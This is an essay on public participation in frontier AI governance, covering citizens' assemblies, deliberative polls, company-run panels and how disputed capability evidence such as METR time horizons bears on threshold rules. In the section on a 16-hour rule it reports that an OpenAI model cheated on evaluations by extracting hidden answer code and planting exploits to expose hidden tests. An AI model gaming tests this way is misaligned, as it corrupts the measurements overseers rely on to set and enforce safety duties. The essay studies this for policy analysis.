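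Legitimacy is the only justification Badano accepts, but he does not work out what it would require. His premise that citizens hold political authority in equal shares seems to imply at least four requirements.

### What equal authority asks of a process

The public has to join early, probably after someone has worked out the serious options but before anyone has discarded any. Suppose a regulator considers every threshold from one successful break-in in twenty attempts to one in two, discards all but two in private, and then lets citizens choose between those. The regulator has already made most of the decision and used far more than an equal share of authority. But citizens can also join too early. The first forum on biobanks in British Columbia had no concrete options to consider and produced principles that managers could not use.

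The advice must also be able to change a binding rule, meaning that some answer from the participants would have led to a different rule. Otherwise, they share authority in name only. The advice need not prevail every time. A single ballot rarely decides an election either, and Lafont gives good reasons against adopting an assembly's advice automatically.

If not everyone can take part, everyone should have an equal chance of a place. An open call for comments doesn't meet this standard because the replies come mostly from people with time or lawyers. A stakeholder committee doesn't meet it either, because the organisers decide whose interests count.

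Finally, officials who reject the advice owe the public their reasons, because the power they use belongs partly to the people they are overruling, including many who took no part in giving the advice. Published reasons let those people see whether officials overlooked an argument or considered it and disagreed, and they can take that into account at the next election.

The other justifications lead to different designs:

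| | Trust | Civic virtue | Better decisions | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When people join** | Late may be enough, if the event is well publicised | At any stage | While their knowledge can still change the choice, and again after a model's release | Before anyone has discarded the serious options |
| **Effect on the rule** | Enough to avoid disappointing people | None needed | As much as the quality of the advice deserves | A real chance of changing a binding rule |
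| **Who takes part** | People whom the public sees as representing it | As many as possible | People who know something relevant | Everyone, or a group in which everyone had an equal chance of a place |
| **What officials owe afterwards** | Good publicity | Nothing | A check on whether the advice proved right | Public reasons for any advice they reject |

Only the entries on late involvement for trust and on policy effect for civic virtue come from Badano. The rest are inferences, and someone who holds one of these views might fill in a cell differently. The table still helps show when a process serves one purpose and fails another. For example, giving most of the seats to hospital technicians would suit an organiser who wants a sound rule on hospital networks, but not one who cares about equal authority, which requires giving everyone the same chance of a seat.

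### Assemblies on AI in general

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the event with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 said they were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers then drew the members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the region's population. Although the organisers call the event a citizens' assembly, its size and length are closer to the OECD's averages for a citizens' jury.

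Only about one in forty of the people invited volunteered. The organisers suspect that some people skipped the questionnaire because the deadlines were short or because they felt they knew too little about a technical subject. Volunteers were more likely than respondents as a whole to have been to university (49% compared with 44%) and less likely to be on the political right (7% compared with 11%). The second draw brought the share with a university education down to 37.5% and the share on the right up to 8%. It did not balance the members' opinions of AI, although the questionnaire had asked about them, so if enthusiasts were keener to attend than sceptics, or the reverse, the assembly leaned one way from the start.

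The members joined early and were not given a draft to comment on. They grouped their concerns into eight clusters, reduced these to five issues and wrote 20 proposals, half of them for politicians. They wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. As in British Columbia, an open agenda led to broad answers, and one of the ten objectives is simply to adopt a national AI strategy.

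None of this deals specifically with frontier models. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the members wanted limits on how much AI can decide by itself. But none of their proposals specifies what a developer may train or when it must stop. They asked for a federal task force against cybercrime, which might help the nurse's hospital after an attack but would not prevent anyone from training the model used in it.

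The organiser's position was also awkward. The AI Center helped pay for the assembly, hosted it, and supplied the professor who gave the introductory lecture and spoke again at the expert hearings. The members then asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among the examples. They may well have come up with this request themselves, since 57% of the people surveyed already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could judge only the speakers they heard, not what an uninvited critic of research spending would have told them.

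On average, the members left with a more favourable view of AI than they had before. That would please an organiser who wants trust, but showing that the assembly caused the change would have required a comparison with the volunteers who missed out in the second draw. For legitimacy, it matters more that no authority had agreed to respond. Two members of the national parliament spoke on the first day, but the organisers describe the proposals only as a working basis for later debate.

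Edinburgh chose its participants differently. In spring 2026, 99 people from central and local government, the health service, finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public met for a day to discuss Scottish and British plans for AI. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls this a "stakeholder assembly". It was not a citizens' assembly, despite the headline, but the participants recommended that the British government set one up.

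This way of choosing people makes sense on the epistemic argument. A hospital manager and a banker can point out problems in a plan for health data that 99 random residents might miss, and some of the advice was precise. The participants proposed that private companies should get access to Scottish health records only if a legal test shows a public benefit, and that the test should count benefits to society, commerce and science. Someone who objected to care.data would recognise the concern. But legitimacy also requires a fair chance to take part, which a bus driver in Dundee did not have. The officials who attended could already influence these plans.

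The European Commission's panel on democratic resilience, which finished in November 2026, did choose its members by lottery. They came from all 27 member states and met three times. According to The Brussels Times, the agenda covered AI along with social media, technological sovereignty, media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness, so members can have spent only a fraction of their time on AI. The panel also came rather late, because the Commission had presented its main initiative in this field, the European Democracy Shield, a year earlier. The Commission now expects the panel's proposals to build on that plan, which left members able to suggest improvements but with little scope to ask for a different plan.

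### A poll on a law that never took effect

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab got closer to a binding rule in October 2025, when it ran a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which the state had passed in 2024 but not yet brought into force. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act dealt with software that makes predictions and decisions about people, not with generative AI. A program that ranks job applicants is a typical example. Participants discussed consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that build or use such software, and AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing.

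The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The controls are a strength, but both Colorado groups are small. If about half of each group supported a proposal, the Colorado groups would have to differ by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, compared with about 9 points for the national groups.

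Only the smaller sample matters for the legitimacy argument. Colorado's act binds people in Colorado, so a resident of Ohio has no claim to a share in making it. The views of 202 Americans would be better evidence for Congress if it took up a similar bill.

The poll was well timed because the text was still open to change. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. But a separate negotiation appears to have shaped the new text. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group agreed unanimously on changes after months of tension between consumer advocates and the technology industry, and StateScoop reported that its proposal was likely to guide the legislature.

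Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original act was due to take effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as lighter-touch because it removes several duties from the companies that develop and use these systems. The new law applies from January 2027.

The poll may have influenced some legislators, but they did not have to respond to it. Organised interests could bargain over the wording of the law, while the 52 residents could only give their opinion of it. Himmelreich would see little wrong with this, since an elected legislature replaced the act with broad support from both parties. But the governor could easily have given the residents more than a survey by asking the working group to respond in writing to the poll's findings before it finished its proposal. Citizens would then have had a reasoned answer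 while the text could still change, and the legislature would have kept the final decision.

### Panels that AI companies set up

Exercises run by AI companies come closer to frontier models, because a developer decides how its own models behave. Meta has run the largest of those in which participants deliberated with each other. By Landemore's count, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in a 2022 forum on bullying in Meta's virtual-reality platform. Two forums on generative AI followed, in 2023 and 2024. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in one forum on how chatbots should behave. The lab's *AI Wearables* covers another, in which 300 Americans and 250 Indians were asked about privacy and wearable devices.

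These forums take place by video, and software runs much of the discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) explains that its platform manages the speaking queue, prompts silent participants, intervenes when someone is rude and takes each group through a list of proposals with arguments for and against. Near the end, it helps the group write questions for a panel of experts who disagree. This is an efficient way to hear from many people, and quiet participants may do better here than in a town hall. But somebody else writes the proposals. Participants can choose between ways for a chatbot to treat its users, but if the list contains nothing about when a developer must stop training, they have no obvious way to add it.

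In November 2025 six companies tried a shared version on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were comfortable with agents doing low-risk jobs. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but less so if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing.

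The findings are useful to a company that designs agents, but it is harder to see what changed because of them. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which were security, privacy and safeguards. A company has nothing to change if the public shares its priorities, so her answer is weak evidence of the forum's influence. Better evidence would be a product that a company delayed or redesigned because participants disliked it. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, presents the forum as a way of building trust as well as better technology, and a process with no guaranteed effect can still build trust.

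Anthropic's 2023 exercise went further in one respect, because the company trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans. For a few months, people outside the company had visibly shaped the instructions for a real system, but they gained no lasting share in writing those instructions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its main model. A small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore complains that the millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in it.

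Anthropic has since consulted more people, but on a different subject. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. Their answers might improve the product, but they offer little guidance on how much danger a developer may impose on others. The sample also excludes the nurse if she has never used Claude.

OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 that applied, grants to build prototype methods for collecting public views on how people use AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Even a method that works well gives the public no influence until somebody uses it to make a decision.

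*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which many people discuss a question online and a ranking picks out the points on which opposing groups agree. A language model turns those points into draft clauses, experts and members of the public revise the draft, and the public votes on the final text.

The ranking step rewards support across camps rather than popularity alone. Suppose 60 participants belong to one camp and 40 to another. One proposal has the support of 90% of the larger camp and 20% of the smaller, or 62 people. Another has the support of 55% of each camp, or 55 people. A simple count puts the first proposal ahead, but scoring each proposal by its support in the camp that likes it less puts the second ahead, by 55% to 20%. This is one simple form of what researchers call bridging-based ranking,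 and it comes closer than a majority vote to Badano's aim of decisions that every citizen can accept.

The method also has the problem that Steingrüber and Baum found with broad agreement. It can find common ground and draft a clear statement of it, but no particular threshold for a halt would rank well, so someone still has to settle the dispute over where to set it.

Rose thinks companies and governments treated many early efforts as "nice to have" and kept them apart from their core decisions. That judgement has some weight because Rose helped to run one of these efforts, Meta's programme with Stanford, and still believes in public participation.

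### The UN Global Dialogue and the citizens' track

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told them that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" and that nobody had asked those societies for their consent.

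The Dialogue was not designed to obtain that consent. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a high-level plenary segment for governments, followed by one for a mix of stakeholders. The nurse's union might count as a stakeholder, but its delegate would speak for the union. A meeting organised mainly for governments and organisations is not public participation in the sense used here, however many people attend.

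Its written consultation, which the co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, held beforehand, did correct another imbalance. More than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That matters for people in Lagos, who have had little influence over rules made in California or Brussels. But an organisation that writes to the United Nations has staff who follow international meetings, and most people in Lagos do not belong to such an organisation.

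The Dialogue makes no binding rules, so the submissions could not change one. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice (United Nations, 2026). The co-chairs' summary records broad themes, such as protecting children and human rights and narrowing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Governments may later turn some of these themes into rules. If they do, the people who helped choose the themes will have been involved early in the process, which is in the Dialogue's favour.

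The campaign for a citizens' track wants ordinary people included in this process. It began in March 2026 with an online meeting of just over 50 people, described in Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Connected by Data, a British group that works on public influence over data, is the campaign's temporary secretariat. Its submission to the co-chairs, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), argued that a successful Dialogue would draw on the public's appetite to be included.

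The campaign published a white paper in time for Geneva. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) calls for community assemblies and for the infrastructure to connect them with deliberation across borders. Local groups would discuss AI on their own terms, and their conclusions would go to international meetings. By July the campaign was helping to run side events in Geneva. At the end of that month it sent the organisers recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September Citizens' Track on AI held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

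A citizens' track would do well on timing, since international rules for frontier AI hardly exist yet. How well it did on selection would depend on the toolkit. Unless organisers choose members by lottery, a community assembly will attract people who already care about AI, and a global meeting built from a hundred such groups would have the same bias. The greater difficulty is that the track would lead to a body with no rules to change. Even if the campaign succeeded completely in 2027, when the United Nations holds its next Dialogue, citizens would gain only an equal place in a discussion, and a legislature or regulator would still have to act on what they said. The campaigners may be right to start there anyway, because it is easier to get citizens into a process while it is new than after governments have grown used to meeting without them.

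### How many touched a binding rule

The table applies the legitimacy tests to these processes. It omits the test of public reasons because none of the organisers reports a promise to respond publicly to rejected advice.

| Process | About frontier models? | Were options still open? | How people got in | Binding rule at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | No | Yes, members chose the issues | Lottery | None |
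| Stanford poll on Colorado's act, 2025 | No | Yes, lawmakers were revising it | Survey sample, 52 from Colorado | Yes, but the act never took effect |
| Edinburgh event, 2026 | No | Partly, governments already had plans | By sector | None |
| European citizens' panel, 2026 | No, AI was one topic among many | Partly, the Commission's initiative came first | Lottery | None in particular |
| Anthropic's exercise, 2023 | Yes | Yes | About 1,000 Americans | None, private rules |
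| Meta and industry forums, 2022–2025 | In part, through chatbots and agents | Within a set list of proposals | Survey samples | None, private rules |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | In part | The grants tested methods | Varied by team | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | No, AI in general | Yes | Mainly through governments and organisations | None |

Only one of the eight processes dealt with a particular binding law, and that law was about decision software. The processes closest to frontier models concerned rules that a company could rewrite on its own. So none of them gave the public a part in making a binding rule for frontier AI, and the legitimacy argument has not yet been properly tested in this field. Their modest results are therefore not evidence against that argument, but they do weaken any claim that these processes prove the public already has a say.

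The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to an exception. Companies can follow the code to show they meet their duties under the AI Act, and the Commission opened the drafting to outsiders. But most of them were developers, academics and civil-society groups, so the process resembled the Edinburgh event more than a citizens' assembly.

American legislators have offered the public less. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, held nine "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators while neither the press nor the public could watch. They think this helps to explain why several AI bills later failed, but that is hard to show, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations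 and many bills fail after open hearings. Their complaint about reasons does not depend on this claim, because without a full public record, citizens cannot tell which arguments persuaded the senators and so cannot answer those arguments. The new Democratic majority could fix this quickly by holding its hearings in public, though open hearings alone would still leave the talking to experts and executives.

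A proposal in Britain would bring the public closer to the central question. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that would prohibit certain uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the public would be consulted before the government settled the details of the prohibitions. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), gave the government two months to respond.

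A ban on "very powerful" systems means little until someone decides how powerful is too powerful, and whether to measure that by computing power or by what a model can do. Several definitions would probably be defensible, and each would burden different people. Badano's argument is strongest for choices like this one, where ethical principles can rule out some options but not decide among the rest.

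A consultation on the details would pass the test of a binding rule, because Parliament would turn the result into law. It would do less well on timing, since the committee has already recommended the ban itself, though legislators could still reject the ban. Its main weakness would be selection. If the government only issues an open call, developers will send long technical replies about the definition and the nurse probably won't reply. A citizens' jury could spend about four days considering the same definitions alongside the open call, before ministers finish the bill. Ministers could then publish both sets of answers with their own reasons, and Parliament would vote knowing where the jury and the developers had disagreed.

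## When the technical facts are disputed and keep changing

A citizens' jury that has to define a "very powerful" AI system will want to know what today's models can do, but no witness can give it a settled answer. Experts disagree about what tests of these models show, and new models make the results out of date within months. Companies also hold back some of the evidence because competitors or attackers could use it. In an emergency, there is no time to assemble a jury.

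Regulators and their scientists face the same problems. An assembly is less able to handle them in some respects, mainly because its members leave when it ends, but a few of the remedies suit it well.

### What the experts disagree about

The best-known measure of what AI can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours.

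METR published new results in November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies partly on other news reports, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. Figures from inside the companies look far less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time at about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

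These findings can all be true, because most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, whereas researchers often ask for things that are vague or hard to judge. METR has started to test judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

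An assembly can settle part of this dispute by saying what it is worried about, because the figure that matters depends on what the rule is for. A break-in clearly succeeds or fails, so it resembles METR's checkable tasks, and the nurse could take false comfort about her hospital's network from Naam's 16 minutes. OpenAI's figures would be more useful to a legislature that wanted to know whether AI is about to take over AI research.

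A harder problem is that capability has no agreed scale. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that we would need a scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Time horizons do not provide one. The step from 8 hours to 16 might add far more danger than the step from 16 to 32, or far less, so nobody can find the right danger threshold by looking at a graph of time horizons.

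Well-informed people are sometimes wrong. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times. An assembly that heard only these people in the spring would have got a misleading picture, even from such well-qualified witnesses.

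### Evidence that goes out of date

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. By late July, according to the foundation, Claude Opus 5 had reached about 30%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard set-up. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with software that OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory.

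Suppose an assembly heard evidence in March and published its report in September. A witness could honestly have told members that the best models failed nearly every puzzle that people could solve, and members might then have recommended waiting two years before imposing any limits. By September, the witness's claim would no longer have been true, so the report would have recommended waiting for a reason that no longer applied.

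This is bad for trust because the government will have publicised the report. Someone who reads it in September next to the new scores may decide that ninety ordinary people weren't able to judge such a technical subject, although the witness and the members did nothing wrong. A government that wanted to do nothing could also keep quoting the report for years.

This is a problem for legitimacy because the members accepted a delay for models that could solve almost none of the puzzles, and officials would now be applying it to models that solve most of them. A patient who agrees to delay an operation while her tumour is small has not agreed to wait after it has doubled in size, so her doctor has to ask her again.

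Experts' work also goes out of date. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of what might hold back progress changed several times during its review of Anthropic, which took about eleven weeks. But METR still exists in December and can correct its work, while an assembly usually can't because nobody has the power to call its members back.

DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation may slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This works only if a temporary limit makes developers wait too.

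### A rule for models that can do 16-hour tasks

Suppose an assembly recommends extra duties, such as outside audits and stricter security, for any model that can complete 16-hour tasks, and Parliament puts that figure into law. The law's first case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June.

Sol cheated often, and METR caught it doing so more than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of Sol's time horizon therefore depends on how one counts those attempts.

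| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

For example, suppose a model tries ten tasks of about 16 hours each. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 4 out of 10, which is below half, so the rule does not apply. If we exclude the three cheating attempts, the rate is 4 out of 7, or 57%, and the rule applies. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7 out of 10, and the rule also applies.

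METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement of Sol. In May, it had said that its tests could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The assembly would have unknowingly set its threshold at the limit of what anyone could measure.

Under the usual scoring method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a rule that imposes extra duties above a threshold is more likely to exempt the worse-behaved model. METR thinks the wording of instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so a developer might get its model under the threshold by persuading the testers to rephrase a prompt.

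Besides deciding how to treat cheating, the law would have to specify how reliable the model must be. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. An attacker can keep trying, and three independent attempts at a task the model completes half the time give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. So 50% reliability is already alarming if the rule is about attacks, but even 80% would be far too low if it is about letting AI manage a hospital's drug orders.

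Even the choice of test tasks can affect estimates of what a model can do. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold based on such estimates even if nobody had changed it.

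The developer should not choose the measure, since it pays for the extra duties. METR has the expertise, but it designed its scoring to track progress, not to decide who must hire an auditor. Ninety residents cannot write a scoring protocol, but they can answer a plain question that the protocol depends on: if a model gets the result by breaking the rules of the test, should we treat it as able to get the result?

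The nurse might say that cheating should count, because a criminal who attacks her hospital will not care how the model gets in. An engineer could reply that exploiting a bug in a test may take minutes and be no evidence that the model can work on a real network for 16 hours. Both points are good. The assembly should state the purpose of the rule, and the engineers should work out which kinds of cheating matter for that purpose. A regulator should then publish the scoring method before anyone runs the test, because afterwards everybody will know which method lets the model pass.

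The assembly also has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the duties apply unless testers can rule out a horizon of 16 hours, they apply to Sol under all three ways of counting cheating, since none of the results rules it out. If the duties apply only once testers have confirmed such a horizon, they don't apply to Sol under any of the three, because two of the intervals include shorter horizons and METR does not trust the largest figure. In this case, the choice about doubt matters more than how to count cheating, and people don't need technical training to have a view on it.

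### Evidence that the public cannot see

METR's review of Anthropic also shows how secrecy affects a briefing. The company gave METR data about unreleased models and let it interview staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose which ones depended on material it could not show.

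Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His defence, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the danger worse. This is a serious reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one.

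An assembly that met in September 2026 would have had to rely on the risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

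Members might have accepted "not yet by a factor of 2" as reassurance and recommended no new duties. Although nobody would have lied to them, their agreement would carry less weight than if they had known how close the estimate was, and Anthropic would have had more influence on the result than its share of authority allows. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, by contrast, the witness passed on everything anyone knew, and a decision based on that kind of honest mistake can reasonably stand until someone corrects it. If the briefing was selective, the people who lost have good reason to say that they never had a fair hearing.

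In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Laws govern how regulators handle secrets. A medicines agency can demand a company's unpublished trial data, and its staff face penalties if they leak it. An assembly could swear a few of its members to secrecy and let them read everything, but the other members would then have to trust them without seeing the evidence, which is the kind of blind deference Lafont worries about.

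A better arrangement is for an inspector with full access to check the briefing and tell members whether the missing evidence would make them more or less worried. Members can decide how much risk of an attack is acceptable without knowing how to carry one out, but they need to know roughly how large the risk is. The redactions here went uncomfortably far because, according to KSL, they limited the detail METR could give about the size of the acceleration.

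### Who picks the witnesses

Members of a mini-public learn most of what they know about frontier AI from witnesses, so the choice of witnesses strongly affects the result. Mini-publics have chosen them in different ways. In British Columbia the speakers came from a range of backgrounds, Stanford's polls use experts who disagree, and the Swiss assembly heard first from its host university.

Giving each side equal time can mislead an assembly. If nineteen engineers think a test is sound and one does not, a panel with one of each makes the question look open. Giving time in proportion to the number of experts on each side can leave too little for a minority that turns out to be right. That rule would have served an assembly badly in the spring, when few people expected Anthropic's progress to double in speed. Many of the experts also work for the companies, so the rule would give company employees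 most of the speaking time.

Evaluators are also independent only to a degree. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers, as KSL explains, but the developers provide the access and computing credits it uses for testing. In its report on Sol, METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR adds that it did not change any conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review. Members should still hear from METR, along with this warning.

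Three practices would help more than a perfect balance of speakers. Opposing experts could write a joint statement beforehand that says where they agree and which measurement would change their minds. Assembly members could call their own witnesses after the first weekend, when they know enough to notice who is missing. Each witness could also make a few dated predictions, such as the best model's score on a given test in six months. Members of an eleven-month assembly would see some of these predictions come true or fail before they vote.

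Expert agencies have long used advisory committees whose members have ties to industry, and usually require members to declare those ties. An assembly should require at least as much. One advantage it has over a committee is that its members don't need future grants or jobs from the people they question.

### Dividing the work

Xiyue, in *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (August 2026), would keep assemblies away from the questions on which the facts move fastest. The essay separates four tasks:

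1. **Setting values.** An assembly decides what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear to get it.
2. **Diagnosing an incident.** Experts find out what went wrong.
3. **Responding to an emergency.** Officials act, within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance.
4. **Reviewing the response.** An assembly judges afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately.

Xiyue argues that diagnosis should be left to specialists because it has to happen quickly, it takes knowledge that members rarely have, and sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. Decisions about values benefit from a slower process, because people need time to think about what they would give up. Xiyue's example is the French climate convention, whose members started from an emissions target and worked out measures that would spread the burden fairly.

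This division is sensible, and it works well when evidence goes out of date. Test scores do not overturn a judgement such as "no company may put hospitals at serious risk to get a product out sooner", which was as reasonable in September 2026 as it had been in March.

Expert agencies already work in a similar way, but legislators often define their purpose in terms as vague as "a serious ability" to break into networks. An assembly could make such terms more precise.

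### Where facts and values mix

The objection is that values and facts can't be separated so neatly. A risk threshold depends on both, as the 16-hour rule showed. To set this seemingly technical standard, someone had to decide how much danger justifies an audit, and then guess that 16 hours roughly corresponds to that level of danger.

How much evidence is enough depends on values too, because there is a risk of acting on a wrong conclusion, which philosophers of science call inductive risk. Suppose p is the probability that a model is dangerous. Let C be the harm from imposing the duties on a harmless model, and L the harm from failing to impose them on a dangerous one. The duties are worth imposing when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is above C/(C + L).

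If the owner of the software firm thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, she will want the duties only when p is above 50%. If the nurse thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad, she will want them when p is above 10%. If the engineers put p at 30%, the owner and the nurse can both accept that figure and still disagree about the rule. An expert who says only that the evidence is "insufficient" is implicitly choosing between their views.

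The formula also suggests how to divide the work. Engineers estimate p, and the assembly decides how bad each mistake would be relative to the other. But engineers can't estimate p until the assembly tells them what counts as dangerous, and to compare the two mistakes, members need to learn from engineers what each would do to hospitals and software firms.

The way results are framed makes this harder. "The model fails three break-in attempts in four" and "the model gets into one network in four" describe the same result, but members may react differently to them. Members will start from the harm of missing a danger if the first slide shows a hospital in darkness, and from the burden of the duties if it shows a translator losing the tool she works with. Whoever writes the question has some influence over the answer, and DemocracyNext points out that people disagree about which of AI's harms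 matter most.

I think the division still works as a method, provided members and engineers meet more than once. Members could first say what they most want to prevent and which mistakes they fear more. Engineers would turn that into two or three possible rules and show which real models each rule would have covered over the past year. If members saw that their 16-hour rule might exempt Sol because it cheats, they would probably want to change the rule. They would be judging results they can understand, without having to design the test.

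Expert agencies mix facts and values just as much. Medicines regulators usually want a trial result that would turn up less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing. The 5% threshold reflects a value judgement about how bad it is to approve a useless drug, and few patients have had a say in it. The mixing of facts and values is therefore no reason to prefer an agency, but whoever sets a threshold should have to explain the value judgement behind it.

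### Limits set before an emergency

Suppose a regulator learns that criminals are using a new model to break into hospitals' computer systems. Choosing the members of an assembly would take too long to help the patients. Under Xiyue's proposal, an assembly would have met the year before and helped to decide what officials may do in such an emergency. For example, they might be allowed to suspend access to a model for fourteen days without a court order, provided they publish their reasons within three days and do not use the power to restrict political speech. Any extension would need a vote in parliament.

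This is consistent with the legitimacy argument. The firm's owner did not agree to this suspension, but she had the same chance as everyone else to help set its limits. It is also consistent with the trust argument, provided people had heard of the limits before the emergency.

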